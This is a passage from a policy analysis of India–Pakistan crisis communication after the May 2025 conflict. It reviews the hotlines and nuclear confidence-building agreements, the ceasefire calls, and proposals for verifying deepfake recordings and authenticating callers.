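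The same article cites the Biden administration's 2023 agreement with seven technology companies as a model for getting firms to add safeguards. The companies' promises included developing watermarks or similar marks. Synthetic media without usable marks was still widespread two years later, so India's decision to make marks compulsory is understandable, even if people who make fakes can avoid them.

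The proposals for broadcasters are mostly about checking material before airing it. Khan and colleagues ask newsrooms to verify footage from users, AI images and battlefield claims. South Asian Voices suggests funding independent press councils and public-interest journalism through private donations, because commercial pressure rewards sensational coverage.

During the crisis the Indian government issued advisories telling channels not to show troop movements live and warning, through the home ministry, that dramatised coverage could dull the public's response to real emergencies. Neither advisory required reports to be accurate. In late October 2026 the government issued new directions to private satellite channels, followed in early November by similar ones to news sites and streaming services. Hindustan Times' *Centre asks OTT platforms, news sites to time-stamp visuals* (2026) lists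 the time-stamping of visuals and AI-generated content among the nine areas where publishers should take more care.

Of these official measures, only time stamps directly target recycled footage, the most common kind of fake in BOOM's checks. If Aaj Tak and ABP News had put the true date and place on their pictures of Israeli air strikes, viewers would have known they were from Gaza in October 2023. But a channel that takes a clip from X may know only when it was posted there, and a wrong date would make an old video look more authentic. The stamp is useful only if someone in the newsroom has first run a reverse image search, which takes minutes and which the channels could have done in May 2025 without any rule.

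## Hotlines and other direct channels

Labels, provenance marks and blocking orders affect what the public sees. A government that finds a recording of a rival general can also ask the rival government whether the recording is genuine. India and Pakistan could use their existing telephone lines and agreements to ask, although they created them for other purposes.

### The existing lines and agreements

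| Channel or agreement | Date | Purpose | Recent use or status |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGMO hotline | Already in use by 2004 | Contact between the two armies' heads of operations | Ceasefire of 10 May 2025 and later contacts |
| Foreign secretaries' hotline | Agreed in 2004 | Preventing misunderstandings and reducing nuclear risks | No known use in a crisis |
| Maritime agencies' line | 2005 | Incidents at sea, mostly involving fishing boats | No known role in May 2025 |
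| Agreement on nuclear installations | Signed in 1988, in force since 1991 | Ban on attacking nuclear sites, with a yearly exchange of lists | Latest exchange on 1 January 2026 |
| Agreement on missile-test notice | 2005 | Warning of ballistic missile tests | Renews itself every five years |
| Agreement on nuclear accidents | 2007 | Immediate notice of accidents with nuclear weapons | Ran until 2022, later status unclear |

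India and Pakistan use the DGMO hotline more than any other direct channel. Kohlmeier's *India, Pakistan Hold Nuclear Talks* (2004) reports that the two armies had already used it to calm the Kashmir border after violence there. In June 2004 the two governments agreed that the line would be "upgraded, dedicated and secured" and that their foreign secretaries would also have one, according to the *Joint Statement of India-Pakistan Expert-Level Talks on Nuclear CBMs* (2004). CBMs, or confidence-building measures, are steps that rivals take to reduce mistrust. Stimson Center's policy memo *Nuclear Risk Reduction Between India and Pakistan* (2024) calls the foreign secretaries' hotline the most important of these measures in a crisis and notes that nobody is known to have used it in one.

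The *Agreement on the Prohibition of Attack against Nuclear Installations and Facilities* (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 1988) forbids "any action aimed at causing the destruction of, or damage to" the other country's nuclear installations. These include reactors, enrichment plants and stores of significant quantities of radioactive material. Every 1 January the two countries exchange the latitude and longitude of their sites. They did so in 2026, less than eight months after the fighting, for the 35th year in a row, according to News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026). The lists probably omit some sites connected with nuclear weapons, so the exchange is reassuring mainly because it has continued every year.

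If an Indian drone came down in the Kirana Hills by accident, as General Chauhan thinks, India did not break the agreement, because it bans only actions "aimed" at causing damage. But only India could have told Pakistan that it was an accident.

The 2005 agreement covers surface-to-surface ballistic missiles launched from land or sea by either country. The text in the Stimson Center's *Agreement on Pre-Notification of Flight Testing of Ballistic Missiles* (2012) requires a country planning a test to give at least three days' notice of a five-day launch window, through the foreign ministries and high commissions. The country must launch from at least 40 kilometres behind the border or the Line of Control and aim at an area at least 70 kilometres behind it. A government that has received this notice can recognise a video of the test even if somebody presents it as an attack. The agreement does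 not require notice of cruise missile tests, such as those of the BrahMos.

The 2007 *Agreement on Reducing the Risk from Accidents Relating to Nuclear Weapons* is the most useful one against a fake. Each side must immediately tell the other about an accident with its nuclear weapons that could spread fallout across the border or risk starting a nuclear war. Article 4, in the text from India's Ministry of External Affairs, directs both sides to use the two hotlines to send or request urgent information. India could have used that article to ask about the forged letter on a radiation leak that circulated on 12 May 2025.

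The 2007 agreement lasts five years and continues only if both governments extend it. They did so in 2012 and again until 2022, according to Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *India responds positively to Pakistan's proposal for extension in the bilateral Agreement* (2017). It is unclear whether they have extended it since. If they have not, they can still call each other, but neither has a duty under this agreement to report an accident.

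### The calls of 7–10 May 2025

Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, then India's DGMO, said he had tried to reach his Pakistani counterpart on the hotline straight after the strikes on the first day of the fighting, to explain why India felt compelled to attack. Pakistan "brusquely turned down" the request and told him a severe response was inevitable, the Free Press Journal reported.

Pakistan agrees that India contacted it and that it put India off until it had retaliated, but its spokesman, Lieutenant General Chaudhry, gave different accounts of what India wanted. In *How India and Pakistan pulled back from the brink*, a Reuters reconstruction published by BusinessWorld, he says India asked for a call between the DGMOs after its strikes of 7 May. *How India and Pakistan walked back from brink of all-out war* (Singh, 2025) quotes him as saying that India asked for a ceasefire after 8 and 9 May.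 Asking for a ceasefire goes much further than asking for a call, and nobody has published a record of the contacts.

The line was therefore available for the first three days, and Pakistan chose not to talk. The Chaudhry deepfake, in which the general appears to urge India to choose dialogue, surfaced on 8 May, a day after India's strikes. If Ghai's account is right, the Pakistani army had already told his headquarters that it would not talk, which gave India a reason to doubt the video.

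Clary's paper for the Stimson Center pieces together the calls of 10 May from press reports and a timeline that Indian officials reportedly gave to members of parliament. In Indian time, they went roughly as follows:

- **9:15 am:** Pakistan's DGMO called on the hotline, but Ghai did not take the call. India says he was in meetings. Clary thinks Delhi was probably still deciding what he should say.
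- **10:38 am:** The Pakistani side may have had a short conversation with India about its fear of an imminent attack on Karachi port. The only source is Shishir Gupta, a journalist close to the Indian government.
- **About 11:30 am:** The US State Department announced that Rubio had spoken to India's foreign minister, Subrahmanyam Jaishankar. According to Gupta, Jaishankar told Rubio that any ceasefire proposal had to come through the military line.
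- **Shortly after noon:** Pakistan's foreign ministry repeated the request for a call through its mission in Delhi.
- **1:15 pm:** The two DGMOs spoke briefly.
- **About 3:30 pm:** They spoke again and agreed to stop all firing from 5 pm.

The Indian navy was manoeuvring in the western Indian Ocean, which was reason enough to worry about Karachi's port. The false reports that the city was burning may therefore not have prompted the 10:38 conversation, if it took place. Whatever caused the fear, asking India about it was a sensible use of the line.

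The two DGMOs first spoke four hours after Pakistan first tried to make contact. That delay was tolerable because neither army launched another major attack in the meantime. It would have been far too long if they had needed to establish whether a recording of a nuclear order was genuine.

After the ceasefire the hotline stayed in use, partly to address the public at home. On 11 May Ghai told a press conference that India had sent a "hotline message" about violations of the truce the night before, and that it would answer any repetition "fiercely and punitively", as The Week's *Hotline message sent to Pak DGMO highlighting violation of May 10 understanding* (2025) reported. The DGMOs spoke again on 12 May. In July Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, said the two militaries were still communicating but there was no political contact, according to Associated Press of Pakistan's *Pakistan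 open to composite dialogue with India, as ceasefire holds*.

### What the mediators added

American officials were worried before the heaviest night of fighting. On 9 May Vice President JD Vance called Modi and described a way out of the crisis that Rubio and his staff understood Pakistan would accept. Two sources told Reuters that Modi was non-committal, and one said he warned that India would answer any Pakistani escalation with greater force. Rubio then called both sides through the night.

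Rubio's calls gave each side the impression that the other was ready to stop. Dar told Reuters, "Rubio said that Indians were ready to stop." An Indian official who knew about Rubio's call to Jaishankar said Rubio had passed on a message that Pakistan was willing to stop if India did. Both accounts can be true, because a mediator can tell each government that the other is willing without either having to ask first.

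A hotline requires one side to call first, and a general who expects his call to be described as begging has a reason not to make it. In August 2026, India and Pakistan were still disputing who had asked for the truce. Calls at fixed times remove much of this deterrent, and the DGMOs used this approach when they set the time of their next conversation in advance.

Before the fighting, Pakistan had also tried to revive the channel between the two countries' national security advisers, which had helped to calm earlier crises. It appointed the head of its main intelligence agency, Lieutenant General Asim Malik, as its adviser. There is no good evidence that he and his Indian counterpart, Ajit Doval, spoke directly during the four days.

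The Arms Control Association's *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange* also credits leaders from China, Iran, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Britain with urging the two sides to stop. Clary found no public record of what, if anything, the Iranian, Saudi and Chinese officials achieved. The evidence for the American role is stronger because the State Department announced several of the calls at the time, and Indian and Pakistani officials described what Rubio told them. According to Singh, Washington also assured Pakistan that India would keep to the terms.

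### The missile of March 2022

The clearest case of an unused line came in peacetime, when an Indian missile landed in Pakistan by accident on 9 March 2022. The 2024 Stimson Center memo, which identifies the missile as a BrahMos, criticises India's foreign secretary for not calling his Pakistani counterpart that day. A call could have eased tension and helped rebut the argument that India had fired the missile on purpose. India acknowledged the accident only two days later.

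None of the three agreements clearly required India to call. The missile-test agreement covers ballistic missiles, but the BrahMos is a cruise missile. The 2007 agreement covers accidents with nuclear weapons, but India classifies the BrahMos as conventional. Pakistan believes the missile can carry a nuclear warhead, so it could reasonably have seen the accident as the kind of nuclear misunderstanding that the foreign secretaries' line was meant to prevent.

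The memo argues that the 2005 agreement should cover cruise missiles, because with advance notice Pakistan could have prepared for a missile that went off course. Advance notice would help when a planned test goes wrong, but India said this missile fired during routine maintenance, and an unintended launch can't be announced beforehand. A duty to report any missile that crosses the border, whatever its type, would fit the case better.

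It is not publicly known why India's foreign secretary did not call. Officials may not have understood at first what had happened, or may have hoped to avoid embarrassment. Pakistan could also have called to ask what had landed on its territory, but the memo records no attempt by either side to use the foreign secretaries' line.

### How a call could deal with a fake

Suppose that a recording appears during the next crisis in which a Pakistani general seems to order an attack. An Indian headquarters that wanted to check it by hotline could proceed like this:

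1. Save a copy, and write down who seems to be speaking and what he orders.
2. Call the other headquarters on the dedicated line and confirm who has answered.
3. Ask a narrow question, such as whether the general said these words. A question about Pakistan's plans would invite a speech.
4. Wait while the Pakistani officer checks with the general's staff. He can then confirm the recording, deny it or say that he needs more time.
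5. Ask for something that India can check for itself. Pakistan might point to the original video or put the general on live television. It could also name units that satellites would show still in their barracks.
6. Write down the answer, and agree what each side will tell the public.

On 8 May 2025, the fifth step would have exposed the Chaudhry clip within minutes, because the original press conference was on ISPR's YouTube channel.

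The fourth step is much less useful for some fakes than for others. Suppose an Indian officer thinks there is a 10% chance that a recording of a Pakistani general ordering an attack is genuine. Pakistan has strong reason to deny it whether or not he gave the order. If Pakistan would deny a genuine order 95% of the time and a fake one every time, a denial lowers the chance that the recording is genuine only from 10% to about 9.5%.

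A denial is more informative if the recording shows the general asking for a truce, because an army that wanted one would have little reason to hide this from its opponent on a private line. If Pakistan would deny a genuine request only 5% of the time, a denial lowers the chance that the recording is genuine from 10% to about 0.6%. Hotline denials are therefore good at exposing false admissions of defeat, which were common in May 2025. They are much less useful against a fake order to attack, which is more dangerous, so the independent check in the fifth step matters most there.

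A side that causes an accident can report it over a hotline before the other side asks. Because an early admission is embarrassing and gives away information, such as where the missile came from, a government that meant to attack would be less likely to make one. India's 2022 admission that it had accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan would have been more convincing on the first day, before Pakistan's army described the incident publicly.

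### What a hotline cannot do

An honest denial may still be mistaken. The Indian air force's denial of a hit on the Kirana Hills, for example, now seems to have been wrong. If Pakistan had asked over the hotline, Ghai would presumably have given the same denial in good faith.

A denial can also be dishonest, and a hotline alone gives neither side a reason to believe the other. Pakistan publicly denied its drone attacks on the nights of 7–8 and 8–9 May, and its DGMO is unlikely to have admitted them in private during those denials. An officer who has caught the other side lying about drones will discount what it tells him about a recording. A government that lies on the hotline may not be believed later when it needs to be, but this is a weak deterrent if it expects the line to go unused for years.

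The DGMOs' conversations are private, so if the Pakistani DGMO had told Ghai that the Chaudhry clip was fake, newspapers would have gone on quoting it until somebody said so publicly. Article 5 of the 2007 agreement even forbids either side to share what it learns with third parties without the other's consent, except where the environment, public health or safety is concerned. A joint public denial would help more, but each government would have to vouch for the other during a war, and many viewers would trust neither.

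### Proving who is on the line

Voice cloning makes recognising a caller's voice a less reliable way to confirm who is calling. The hoaxer who alarmed Pakistan's president in 2008 needed only a mobile phone and a convincing manner. Faking a call on the DGMO line is much harder, since a forger would need access to one of the two headquarters or to the equipment between them.

Encryption scrambles a call so that only equipment with the right key can decode it. This keeps outsiders from listening or inserting a cloned voice, but it does not show who is holding the handset. The 2024 Stimson Center memo recommends encrypting the existing hotlines, although the two governments had promised to make theirs "secured" twenty years earlier, so it is unclear how far the upgrade went.

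A list of codes can establish that the caller is authorised. Both headquarters keep the same sealed list of random six-digit numbers. The caller reads out the first unused number, the officer who answers replies with the next, and both cross them off. A forger with a perfect copy of a general's voice but no list has one chance in a million of guessing the right number. The codes fail if somebody steals the list or an insider makes the call.

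Written messages avoid the risk of faked voices. The line between Washington and Moscow has carried text since it opened in 1963, which also gives both sides an exact record. Text still needs codes or a digital signature, because anyone could write a message in a general's name.

Officials are most vulnerable to a faked call when the hotline seems to be down, because a caller with a familiar voice can then use an ordinary telephone and claim that the hotline has failed and the matter is urgent. The safe response is to hang up, call back on a number already on file and confirm the message by a second route. On 10 May, Pakistan's mission in Delhi provided a second route by repeating the request for a call. Pakistan was probably trying to hurry India, but a forger would have had to fake both a military line and a diplomatic mission.

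India and Pakistan weakened that second route in April 2025, when they expelled each other's military advisers and cut the staff of their high commissions. The advisers and staff are needed most when the two armies are not answering each other's calls.

### Proposals for better channels

Neither government has formally proposed a hotline or protocol for deepfakes, at least in public. Existing proposals concern crisis communication in general, and most come from researchers.

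The 2024 Stimson Center memo recommends that officials actually use the existing hotlines, that both governments agree in advance who calls whom and who decides in a crisis, and that they practise in joint exercises. It also cites Harry Hannah's proposal for a line between the two countries' national and nuclear command authorities, which would decide on the use of nuclear weapons. In a nuclear scare, such a line would be quicker than passing a question through the DGMOs.

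Neither government has published an objection to the exercises or to Hannah's line, but they disagree about what any talks should cover. India's defence minister said in July 2026 that his country would talk only about Pakistani-administered Kashmir, while Dar wanted a "composite dialogue" on all disputes. The memo recommends separating nuclear talks from the political quarrel. The three nuclear measures the two countries agreed between 2004 and 2007, however, came out of a wider dialogue that also covered Kashmir, at a time when relations were much better. The two countries last held expert talks on nuclear confidence-building in December 2012.

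The memo also proposes nuclear risk reduction centres modelled on those the United States and the Soviet Union set up in the 1980s. Staff on both sides would exchange notices and data every day, so they would already know one another and the procedure when a crisis began. The centres would suit disputed recordings well, because staff could compare files without involving a general.

India's known objection is to a similar proposal, made by Pakistan in 2012, that the two countries exchange information on nuclear safety and notify each other early of nuclear emergencies. India replied that multilateral treaties under the International Atomic Energy Agency already provided for this. According to the memo, however, one of those treaties encourages neighbours to add arrangements of their own. India's objection is also weaker for fake recordings, since a treaty on reactor accidents offers no way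 to check whether a recording is genuine. The centres are still only a proposal. Pakistan has not publicly opposed them, but it relies on keeping India uncertain about when Pakistan would use nuclear weapons, so it might want to limit what its staff could say.

CATALINK, a design from the Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian think tank, would let leaders of nuclear-armed states send each other short authenticated messages even if ordinary networks failed. Its main attraction for South Asia is that messages would not depend on a voice or a single cable. But several countries would share the system, and India has insisted since 1972 on settling its disputes with Pakistan bilaterally. Pakistan might welcome other countries' involvement, but would need to trust equipment that its rivals also used. Neither country is known to have joined, and no government is known to use it.

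#### Joint inquiries and outside verification

A joint inquiry would address who carried out an attack, which a hotline can't settle. Pakistan demanded a joint probe of the 2022 missile and offered to take part in a neutral investigation after Pahalgam. India refused both. It ran its own investigation of the missile and dismissed three air force officers. On Pahalgam, Misri argued that Pakistan had used the evidence from earlier attacks to cover its tracks.

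India's objection is stronger when investigators would have to disclose witnesses' names or its intelligence agencies' methods. It is weaker for a missile, where the evidence is mostly wreckage and launch records. Joint work on attacks also has a poor record. In 2006 the two governments agreed to create a joint anti-terrorism mechanism, but it lapsed after the 2008 Mumbai attacks. Pakistan can be accused of asking for inquiries mainly when India is the accuser or at fault.

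A neutral third party could examine evidence that neither side wants to give the other. In principle, each government could send a sample of a general's genuine speech to a laboratory that both trust, which would report only whether the disputed clip matched. India accepted American help to end the crises of 1990, 1999 and 2001–02, but has resisted outside involvement in the Kashmir dispute itself. Testing one recording would be more like crisis help than mediation over Kashmir, though Delhi might fear that outsiders would next be asked to judge an attack. Pakistan usually favours outside involvement, but might be less willing if the disputed recording were a genuine intercept, like those of Musharraf's calls in 1999.

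#### Updating the old agreements

Wan of SIPRI wants states to update their crisis prevention and management arrangements to cover new technology. He cites Norway and Russia, which in 2021 updated their agreement on incidents at sea to cover remotely operated underwater vehicles, although relations were already poor. He also points to regional groups that have named contact officers for cyber incidents. He warns about AI-made falsehoods in the India–Pakistan crisis but does not propose a channel for dealing with them. Neither India nor Pakistan is known to have responded to his paper.

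The 2005 agreement provides for consultations every year and allows amendments, and the 2007 agreement allows both if the governments agree. The two governments could therefore amend the agreements to cover disputed recordings without negotiating a new treaty, provided that the 2007 agreement is still in force or they revive it. A short clause could let either side ask about recordings of listed officials, such as the prime ministers, the army chiefs and the heads of the nuclear commands. It could set a time limit for a first reply, perhaps fifteen minutes, and allow the answer "we are still checking".

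Both governments would have reasons to hesitate. Either could flood the other with questions to tie up its staff, or learn how its command works from how quickly it answers. Each would also be promising to help expose fakes that favoured its own side.
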